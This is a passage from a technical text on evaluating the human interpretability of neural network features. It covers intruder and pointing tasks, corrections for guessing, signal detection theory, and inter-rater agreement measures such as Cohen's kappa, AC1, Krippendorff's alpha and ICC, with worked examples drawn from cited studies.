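*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to see whether units become easier to understand as networks grow. It compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. Online workers gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and the analysis used the 76,000 that passed every quality check.

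Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all nine networks. It was lower for two of the newest, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than for the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1). Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and found no differences of practical importance. This is good evidence that scale alone does not make single units much clearer. The study did not test SAE features, so it does not show whether those are clearer in larger networks.

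They also made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from slightly less extreme points, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, while keeping the reference images as extreme as before. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to 50% when they were synthetic images. Units with high accuracy on the easy version did not necessarily have high accuracy on the harder ones.

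It is unclear how much of this drop is due to the units and how much is due to the raters. A unit might respond to something different at lower activations, which would make the reference images misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. But a mixed unit's activations could also taper smoothly if its response changed gradually. The Arabic feature described by Bricken and colleagues shifted gradually from Arabic to other text as its activation fell. Whether the drop is due to the units or the raters, a high score on the easy version is weak evidence about the rest of the activation range.

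### Comparing scores from different tasks

We cannot directly compare 65% on a task with five options to 80% on a task with two, because guessing alone gives 20% on one and 50% on the other. The simplest correction assumes that a rater knows the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guesses among all $m$ options on the rest. The rater's accuracy is then $p = k + (1-k)/m$, and solving for $k$ gives

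$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

For the intruder task, this is (0.65 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.56. An accuracy of 80% with two options becomes (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.60.

Raters often have partial knowledge, but the correction for guessing assumes that they either know the answer or have no idea. Suppose a rater can always rule out three of the five texts but can never decide between the other two. This rater is right half the time, so the corrected score is 0.375, the same as if they had known the answer on 37.5% of the trials and guessed at random on the rest.

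Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, allows for partial knowledge. It assumes that each input gives the rater a noisy impression of how well it fits the feature. These impressions are stronger on average for inputs that activate the feature, and the sensitivity $d'$ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If raters see one input at a time and say whether it activates the feature,

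$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often raters say yes to activating inputs, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes to non-activating inputs. The function $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

Suppose one rater says yes to 84% of the activating texts and 16% of the others, while a more lenient rater says yes to 98% and 50%. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of text, their accuracies are 84% and 74%. But $d'$ is about 2 for both, so they distinguish the texts equally well and differ only in how readily they say yes. Using $d'$ solves the same problem as correcting for severe and lenient raters on a rating scale.

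When a rater must choose one of several inputs, leniency no longer matters, because everyone picks exactly one. With $m$ options, the probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. The formula averages, over every strength $x$ the correct option's impression might have, the probability that all the other impressions are weaker. With two options, it simplifies to $p = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$.

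The table applies both corrections to the average accuracies, which is enough to see how the corrections differ:

| Task | Accuracy | Guessing | Corrected for guessing | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder among five texts, all deciles | 65% | 20% | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Intruder among five texts, strongest deciles | 78% | 20% | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| Two images, synthetic references, 2020 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.3 |
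| Two images, photographs as references, 2020 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| Two images, photographs as references, 2023 | about 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.2 |

Which task scores higher depends on the correction. After correcting for guessing, the 2023 image task scores slightly higher than the intruder task across all deciles (0.60 and 0.56), but its $d'$ is lower (1.2 and 1.5). The $d'$ for the intruder task is probably too low, because the formula is meant for raters who already know what to look for, and these raters had to work out what the feature was from the same five texts. Such scores are therefore a poor basis for judging whether language features or image units are clearer, and comparisons within one task are much safer.

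### When uninformed raters beat chance

Both corrections also assume that a rater who knows nothing about the feature scores exactly 50% or 20%. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this for the two-image task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants still saw the images that activate the unit least.

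Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both significantly above 50%. They probably worked by elimination. In the example that Colin and colleagues show, one of the two new images clearly belongs with the minimally activating images of corn. A participant could see that the unit does not detect corn and choose the other image without knowing what the unit does detect.

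Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, 60% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above.

But it is also reasonable to divide each network's gain over its baseline by the most it could have gained. That maximum is 40 points for ResNet-50, whose baseline is 60%, and 46.4 points for ViT-B/32, whose baseline is 53.6%. This amounts to putting each baseline in place of $1/m$ in the guessing formula, and it gives 0.23/0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464 for ViT-B/32, both about 0.57. The control experiment therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is clearer, but doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is. It is also debatable whether elimination should count for nothing, since knowing what a unit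 does not respond to is knowledge about the unit, though much less than people usually mean by understanding it.

### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out wrong options. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and tested between 545 and 1,305 features from each. Their analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 participants. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph.

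In the pointing task, they then saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would be active. The answer key was a heatmap of that photograph, which researchers make by hiding random parts of the image and recording how the feature's activation changes. To score a click, Colin and colleagues found the share $p$ of the photograph's pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked one. They also found the same share $p_\mu$ for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

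$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If a feature is active in one small spot and 80% of the pixels are below the mean, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.20, or 0.75. If a feature is spread out and half of the pixels are below the mean, the same click scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40/0.50, or 0.90.

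The average score from random clicking depends on the feature, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance. A random click falls below the mean with probability $p_\mu$ and then scores 0.25 on average; otherwise it averages 0.75. The overall average is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.50 for the spread-out feature but only 0.35 for the small spot. This strengthens the study's finding that people did better on networks whose features were concentrated in small areas, because random clicks score lower on such features.

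In the naming task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The feature's activations can't supply the answer key here, because they don't show whether a sentence is right. Colin and colleagues instead used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to measure how similar each description was to the most active parts of the nine photographs. On this measure, descriptions of unrelated features scored 0.19. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were to one another. The median scores for each network, along with the average confidence, were:

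| Network | Pointing | Description fits images | Descriptions match each other | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learned from broader data without those labels and serve as a starting point for many tasks. All four did worse than the similarly sized ViT-B on pointing and on both measures of the descriptions.

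The middle of the ranking is less certain. ViT-S, CLIP and DINOv3 scored within 0.007 of one another on pointing. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with another kind of heatmap, ViT-B was still first, but ViT-S dropped below CLIP and DINOv3. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, which was not statistically significant with only six networks. The heatmap used as the answer key for pointing is therefore an estimate, and some of the results depend on how researchers make it.

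Having only six networks also makes it hard to show that two measures are unrelated. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between pointing scores and image classification accuracy, and concluded that how capable a network is doesn't predict how interpretable it is. But the correlation was −0.48, which would be substantial if it held for more networks.

The confidence ratings show why an answer key is useful. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and second to last on how well the descriptions fitted the images. Ranking the models only by how well people said they understood the features would have put DINOv2 first.

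The naming scores need more caution than the pointing scores. CLIP judged the descriptions and was also one of the six networks, although six other judges gave similar results. More importantly, CLIP compared each description with the same nine photographs the participant had just seen. If a feature responded strongly to cats and weakly to invoices, the description "cats" would score very well. The pointing task uses a new photograph, so it at least tests a prediction.

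A rater might do fairly well by ignoring the explanations and always clicking on the main object, because Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for classifying particular photographs, and such features are probably often active there. The instructions warned participants that the feature might be elsewhere, but a better check would be to have some people click without seeing the explanations, as in the 2020 condition with no reference images.

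### The score of a single feature

An average over many features can be precise even if the score of each one is not. If a rater answers $n$ questions about a feature and is right with probability $p$ on each, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy and 15 trials, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/15}$, or about 0.12. Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 40% to 90%, so 15 trials are too few to show whether people find the feature fairly obscure or very clear. Correcting for guessing doesn't help, because it divides the standard error by 0.8 along with the score, raising the error to about 0.15.

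The same arithmetic shows that luck can't explain the overall spread in scores among the 56 features in the intruder study. If people had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly for every feature, then with 15 questions per feature, about 6% of the features would have scored above 80% and about 0.3% would have scored below 30%. In the study, a third scored above 80% and a seventh scored below 30%. Some individual features are probably still in the wrong group.

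Researchers also have to decide what counts as a good score, and *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much this choice matters.

 

That study applied an automated intruder task to features of Boltz-1, a network that predicts molecular structures, with 24 to 54 trials per feature. Its weaker standard required a score significantly above the 20% expected from guessing, and 61 of the 141 features met it. But with 54 trials, a feature can meet that standard with 17 correct answers, an accuracy of 31%, or 0.14 after correcting for guessing. Few people would call that understanding. The study therefore based its results on its stricter standard, an accuracy of at least 50%.

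### How the wrong options affect the score

The difficulty of a performance task depends on its wrong options. Suppose four passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge and the intruder is a recipe. Almost everyone will find the intruder, whether the feature responds to that bridge, to all bridges or to San Francisco. If most features in two SAEs get nearly perfect scores on such questions, the task can't show which SAE is better. An intruder about the Brooklyn Bridge would help distinguish some of these possibilities, but raters would also make more mistakes on features that are clear.

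The base64 feature A/1/1544 shows the same thing. Raters will immediately spot an intruder in ordinary English, so the feature will seem completely clear, but most will have to guess if the intruder is a base64 string that encodes part of an image. Both scores would be correct, but the first only shows that people recognise base64, while the second shows that they can't tell which base64 strings activate the feature.

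Easy intruders can also hide polysemantic features. Suppose a feature responds equally often to cats and invoices at every activation strength, and the intruder is about football. The four activating texts all share one subject in 1/8 of the questions and split two and two in 3/8. In both cases, the football text is the only one whose subject appears just once, so a careful rater finds it. In the other half of the questions, the texts split three and one, and the rater has to guess between the football text and the single cat or invoice text. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%, above the human average of 65% for real features.

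If the feature responds strongly to cats and weakly to invoices, the result can be even more misleading. Paulo and Belrose drew all four texts in a question from the same decile, so a rater would see four cat texts or four invoice texts in nearly every question. The feature could score almost 100% in every decile, even though its meaning changes completely between the top and bottom deciles. Mixing deciles within a question would reveal at least some of these cases.

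Raters can also rely on surface cues. In the intruder task, the highlighted tokens in the four activating texts are those where the feature is active, while those in the intruder are random. If a feature is active on whole phrases, a rater could pick the text with scattered highlights without reading any of the texts. Giving all the texts the same length and nearly the same number of highlights removes some cues, but not this one. One solution is to highlight the tokens in the intruder where another feature is active, so that its highlights also follow a pattern.

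Even without such cues, a rater who can't name what the inputs share can still succeed. Paulo and Belrose don't require a name, but this is a drawback for anyone who needs a label, for example to search through thousands of features. Researchers could measure how much of raters' understanding their descriptions capture by having one group answer questions from examples and write descriptions, then having a second group answer new questions from the descriptions alone. If the first group scored 80% and the second only 55%, the first group would have understood something about the feature that their descriptions didn't convey.

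## Measuring agreement beyond chance

A performance task has an answer key, but a direct rating can only be compared with another person's rating of the same feature. The simplest comparison is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters put in the same category. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs of raters.

Percent agreement can be high even if the raters ignore the items. *Assessing Agreement* (Carletta) considers two coders who each put 95% of items in the same category. If their choices have nothing to do with the items, they still agree 90.5% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Similarly, two people who call almost every feature interpretable will agree on almost all of them, even if neither reads the passages.

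Most agreement coefficients correct for this by comparing the observed agreement $A_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A value of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The coefficients differ in how they define chance and in what they count as a disagreement.

### Cohen's kappa and the prevalence problem

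Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort the same items into categories with no order, such as "yes" and "no". Every mismatch counts as a full disagreement. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

where $p_o$ is the percent agreement and $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items that each rater puts in category $c$.

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 features is interpretable, and agree on 90. Kappa depends heavily on how many of the features they call interpretable:

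| Sample | Both yes | Both no | Only rater 1 yes | Only rater 2 yes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear features | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 82% | 0.44 |
| Half clear features | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.80 |

In the first sample, each rater says yes to 90 of 100 features, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. In the second, each rater says yes to 50, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.80.

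Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described results like the first as a paradox. The strongest reason to see a defect in kappa is that equally good raters could produce both rows. If each rater judges any feature correctly 94.7% of the time and their errors are independent, the expected counts match the second row when half of the features are clear and the first row when 94.7% are. Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.44 even though the raters' accuracy is unchanged.

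But the raters' "no" verdicts are much less reliable in the first sample. Only about five of its features are unclear. Each rater correctly rejects nearly all of these, but also wrongly rejects about five of the 95 clear ones. About half of each rater's rejections are therefore mistakes, compared with about 5% in the second sample. This matters when the ratings are used to discard unclear features, and percent agreement does not show it.

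Kappa reveals the problem because, when both raters say yes equally often, it equals the rate at which rater 2 rejects features that rater 1 rejected, minus the rate at which rater 2 rejects features that rater 1 accepted. Those rates are 5 in 10 and 5 in 90, so kappa is 0.50 − 0.06, or 0.44. This low value correctly indicates that the ratings do little to separate good features from bad ones. It does not show that the raters are poor judges, because the sample contains too few bad features to test how well they can tell the two apart.

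### What AC1 changes

*Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced AC1, Gwet's alternative to kappa, as a more stable coefficient. It has the same form but a different definition of chance:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\pi_q(1-\pi_q)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of categories and $\pi_q$ is the share of all ratings in category $q$. With two categories, chance agreement is at most 0.5, and it falls towards zero as one category's share approaches 1. For the mostly clear sample, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.88. For the other sample, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

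The two coefficients can differ considerably on real data. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder by four pairs of raters, who agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565, and AC1 for the same pair was 0.757. The study describes AC1 as the more reasonable coefficient because it stays closer to percent agreement.

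AC1 stays close to percent agreement, so it also shares that measure's main weakness, which is that it can be high for raters who ignore the items. Carletta's two coders do ignore them, and their AC1 is (0.905 − 0.095)/0.905, or about 0.90, while their kappa is 0. If chance agreement means the agreement people would reach without looking at the features, 0 is the correct value for these coders and AC1 is far too high.

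Kappa can also be uninformative. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) had raters score AI models on several attributes. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. In the first case, one rater must have given every model the same score, so that rater's scores didn't distinguish between the models. In the second, both raters must have given all 14 models the same score, which makes kappa 0/0, or undefined, rather than zero. The paper relied on AC1, describing it as correctly reflecting the high agreement. AC1 does reflect that agreement, but it can't show whether the raters would have noticed a model that deserved a different score.

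The dispute over AC1 and kappa is partly about what people want to measure. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also cites Vach and Gerke, who stress that AC1 replaces the model behind kappa rather than repairing it. Because AC1 and kappa estimate different quantities, AC1's greater stability in those simulations is not necessarily an improvement.

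*Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that some language studies with very uneven categories now report both coefficients. Reporting the four counts would be even more useful. In the mostly clear sample, two percentages calculated from those counts describe the agreement better than either coefficient. The two raters cast 180 yes votes in total, and 170 of them (94%) matched the other rater's vote. They cast 20 no votes, and 10 of them (50%) matched.

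### More raters and ordered scores

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several raters and unordered categories. Each item needs the same number of ratings, $n$, though they can come from different people. If $n_{ij}$ raters put item $i$ in category $j$, the share of pairs that agree on the item is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

If two raters out of three say yes, one pair in three agrees, and $P_i$ is 1/3. Averaging $P_i$ over all items gives $\bar P$, and then

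$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the share of all ratings in category $j$. Because this pools everyone's ratings, it gives a slightly different answer from Cohen's kappa even for two raters. In the mostly clear sample, suppose rater 1 had been the one to say yes in all ten disagreements. Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.46, because raters with different habits agree less often by chance, while Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.44.

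Both kappas treat a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa, for two raters and ordered scores, gives each mismatch a weight $w_{ij}$ that grows with its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that rater 1 scored $i$ and rater 2 scored $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The usual weights are $|i-j|$ or $(i-j)^2$. With squared weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

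Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numbers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement. For categories it is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference.

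The intraclass correlation (ICC) also suits numerical scores. It splits each score into parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far item $i$ differs from it, $b_j$ is how lenient or severe rater $j$ is, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including disagreements about particular items. If every rater scores every item, the two main forms are

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

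The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) counts differences in raters' severity as disagreement, while ICC(3,1) ignores them. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which each item has its own raters, so severity can't be separated from other errors. All three describe a single rater's scores. Versions with $k$ as the second number, such as ICC(2,$k$), describe the average of $k$ raters.

The severe and lenient raters from the section on rating scales show how much the choice matters. The lenient rater rated four features 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the severe rater rated them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

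| Measure | Value | What counts as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | Any difference |
| Agreement within one point | 100% | A gap of two points or more |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Any difference |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.28 | Any difference |
| Weighted kappa, squared weights | 0.71 | The squared gap |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 | The squared gap |
| ICC(1,1) | 0.74 | All variation within an item |
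| ICC(2,1) | 0.77 | Severity and inconsistency |
| ICC(3,1) | 1.00 | Inconsistency only |

All of these values are correct, but which one to use depends on the purpose of the scores. If the scores will only rank the features, ICC(3,1) is the right choice, and it shows perfect agreement. If researchers plan to keep every feature that scores at least 4, ICC(3,1) would be misleading because it ignores differences in rater severity, which affect which features meet the cutoff.

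### Nine evaluators and a gap of one point

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers plain-English questions about the parts of a network, such as what a particular unit responds to. The study is useful here because it reports many agreement measures for the same ratings, although its evaluators judged the system's answers rather than the features themselves.

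For a network that generates faces, nine evaluators made 315 evaluations, or 35 each. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness. Averaged over the qualities, the results were:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement within one point | 78.4% |
| Exact agreement | 32.1% |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.066 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 |

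Chouman and colleagues blame the low coefficients on differences in calibration. Beginners gave an average score of 4.17, intermediate users 4.11 and experts 3.76. The researchers argue that the evaluators agreed on which answers were better but held them to different standards, and they describe 78.4% as strong practical agreement.

Raters can easily agree within one point by chance when most scores are high. Suppose 10% of ratings are 2, 25% are 3, 35% are 4 and 30% are 5. Two people who pick scores at random in these proportions will match exactly 28.5% of the time and differ by one point 43.5% of the time, so they will agree within one point 72% of the time.

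These shares are invented, but judging by the study's numbers, the real figure was probably at least as high. An exact agreement of 32.1% and a Fleiss' kappa of −0.022 imply that the evaluators would have matched exactly about 34% of the time by chance. Shares of 0.04, 0.21, 0.45 and 0.30 would produce both that rate and the study's average score of 4.01. Two people scoring at random in those proportions would be within one point of each other 81% of the time, so the observed 78.4% is weak evidence of agreement beyond chance.

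Differences in severity can lower alpha and ICC(2,1), so the argument about calibration needs a separate test. ICC(3,1) measures how well the evaluators agreed once those differences are removed. Chouman and colleagues don't report it, but it must equal 0.066/(1 − $b$), where $b$ is the share of the variance that comes from severity. For ICC(3,1) to reach even 0.5, severity would have to account for 87% of all the variation in the scores.

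A rough estimate of $b$ is possible because alpha penalises severity slightly more than ICC(2,1) does. If all $k$ evaluators scored the same answers and alpha used squared differences, then approximately

$$\alpha = \frac{k\rho - b}{k - b}$$

where $\rho$ is ICC(2,1). With $k = 9$, $\rho = 0.066$ and $\alpha = 0.021$, this gives a $b$ of about 0.41. So severity probably was a major source of variation, as Chouman and colleagues say. But ignoring it only raises the ICC from 0.066 to 0.066/0.59, or about 0.11. Most of the remaining variation came from evaluators disagreeing about particular answers, or from one evaluator's inconsistency.

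They also cite Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank a set of things, as evidence that the evaluators agreed on which of the seven qualities were strongest. W was 0.260 for this network and 0.083 for a second one, which classifies small pictures. W runs from 0 to 1, but nine people ranking the qualities at random would average about 1/9, or 0.11. The average correlation between two evaluators' rankings is (9W − 1)/8, which is 0.17 for the first network and −0.03 for the second.

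The evaluators could have been careful and still produced these scores. All the answers came from one system, and if they were about equally good, there were few differences in quality for the evaluators to agree on. This is the prevalence problem again, with scores instead of categories. The evaluators may well have been right that the answers were generally good, but their scores are almost useless for telling which answers were better.

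### Two experts and forty features

The results were much better in the study by Liu and colleagues, where two researchers judged descriptions of how a feature's inputs connect to its outputs. They agreed on pass or fail for 37 of the 40 features (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.826. On the full scale from 1 to 5, weighted kappa with squared weights was 0.841.

The high kappa is partly due to the choice of features. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features on which their system had scored low, middle and high. The reported kappa implies a chance agreement of about 57%, as we would expect if each researcher passed roughly 70% of the descriptions. If each had passed 90% and they had still agreed on 92.5%, kappa would have been about 0.58.

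The same two people agreed less when they had to classify the connection between the concept that activates a feature and the concept it promotes. They chose between "Equivalent" (the same concept), "Shift" (different concepts with a clear link) and "Break" (no coherent link). For example, a feature that responds to cats and promotes "cute" is a Shift. They chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features (70%), and kappa was 0.576.

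That kappa implies a chance agreement of about 29%. If two people use three labels in the same proportions, their chance agreement can't be lower than a third, so these two must have used the labels in different proportions. One of them may have seen a link where the other saw none. In that case, sharper definitions would probably help more than extra raters, because the researchers judged these features consistently when asked whether a description was plausible.

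The contrast with the nine evaluators does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the two studies also differ in the number of raters, what they judged and how varied the items were. The difference in variety alone could explain a large part of the gap.

### Agreement between descriptions

Free descriptions are harder to compare because people can express one idea in many ways. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore used a network to measure how much its raters' descriptions varied in meaning.

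The variance in people's descriptions was 0.2505 for the study's own image-generation method, and 0.2643 and 0.2917 for the two methods it was compared with. Lower values mean more similar descriptions, but it is hard to tell from these numbers whether people agreed well or badly, because short descriptions of pictures often resemble one another even when the pictures have nothing in common.

Krippendorff's alpha can correct for this because it works with any measure of disagreement. Researchers could take descriptions of different features, calculate their variance in the same way, and use it as $D_e$. If that variance were 0.30, the best method would score 1 − 0.2505/0.30, or 0.17, and the worst 0.03. If it were 0.60, they would score 0.58 and 0.51. Knowing which feature the raters saw would help us predict what they wrote very little in the first case and a fair amount in the second.

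The correction also keeps vague descriptions from producing a high alpha. If raters describe every feature as "a textured surface", the variance within each feature is very low, but so is the variance between features, and alpha is close to zero.

Correcting for chance can't fix a poor measure of meaning. "Letters in base64 strings" and "digits in base64 strings" are nearly the same sentence, so a network comparing them might well score them as close to full agreement, even though they would describe two separate features in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied. A person sorting the descriptions into groups, without knowing which feature each came from, would be slower but would catch more of these cases.

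### Why there is no general cut-off

Researchers often judge a coefficient against a fixed standard, but these standards vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. Chouman and colleagues cite a rule that an alpha below 0.667 supports only tentative conclusions. The best-known labels come from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary.

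The same cut-off also means different things for different coefficients. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* treats 0.80 or more as excellent for both kappa and AC1. By that standard, Carletta's two coders have excellent agreement on AC1 but fall far below the cut-off on kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1 because its values can't be compared with those of kappa.

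Small samples make a sharp boundary even less meaningful. If the two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues had disagreed about one more feature, kappa for pass or fail would have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.77, moving it from "almost perfect" to "substantial".

Even a precisely measured reliability of 0.8 can't guarantee that ratings are good enough, because it doesn't show what kind of disagreement remains. Reidsma and Carletta make this point about machine-learning training data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. Machine-learning systems can tolerate low reliability if the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement follows a pattern, a system can learn the pattern as though it were real, which makes its measured performance look better than it is.

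The same applies to comparing two SAEs by the share of their features that a rater calls interpretable. Suppose two people rate 100 features from one SAE. Both say yes to 45, both say no to 45, and they disagree about ten. If the disagreements are random, with five in each direction, kappa is 0.80 and both raters put the share at 50%. If instead all ten are grammatical features that only rater 1 accepts, because rater 2 overlooks grammatical patterns, kappa is still 0.80, but the shares are 55% and 45%. Rater 2 could then rate a second SAE ten points higher only because it has no grammatical features.

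## Choosing inputs, raters and sample sizes

When two people give the same feature different scores, an agreement coefficient doesn't show why. One person may be stricter, one may overlook grammatical patterns, or they may have seen different passages. Adding raters averages out differences in strictness, but it can't make up for a bad choice of passages that everyone sees. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source and spend their budget where it helps most.

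### Where the variation comes from

Suppose researchers make several pages of examples for each feature, and every rater scores every page. The score that rater $r$ gives to page $p$ of feature $f$ is

$$x_{frp} = \mu + a_f + b_r + c_{fp} + d_{fr} + e_{frp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_f$ is how far the feature differs from it, and $b_r$ is the rater's severity. The effect of the particular page is $c_{fp}$. The term $d_{fr}$ is the rater's lasting opinion of that one feature, which might be high because the rater happens to know the subject. Everything else, such as slips of attention, goes into $e_{frp}$. If the parts are independent, their variances add up. The variances in this table are invented and add up to 1:

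| Source | Variance | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between features | 0.30 | Nothing, since this is what the scores should measure |
| Rater severity | 0.10 | More raters, or the same raters for every feature |
| A rater's opinion of one feature | 0.15 | More raters for each feature, or a clearer rubric |
| The displayed inputs | 0.20 | More pages for each feature, or longer ones |
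| Everything else | 0.25 | More ratings of any kind |

One rater's score for one page has a reliability of 0.30. If ten people rate each feature and each sees a different page, averaging divides all the error by ten, and the reliability rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 0.81. If all ten see the same page, averaging doesn't reduce the 0.20 that comes from the page. The other errors shrink to 0.05, and the reliability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05), or 0.55.

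Researchers who made only one page per feature could not separate the effect of the page from real differences between features. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) would count both as differences between features and come out at 0.50/0.55, or 0.91. The ten raters would agree that well about those pages, but the scores would change much more than 0.91 suggests if the researchers drew new pages. Making two pages per feature and showing each to half the raters would be enough to reveal the problem.

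This only works for variation that the study samples. If every page comes from the top of the activation range, the cats-and-invoices feature will look the same on all of them, and the study will underestimate the variance between pages.

### How many raters

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings from the reliability $\rho_1$ of one:

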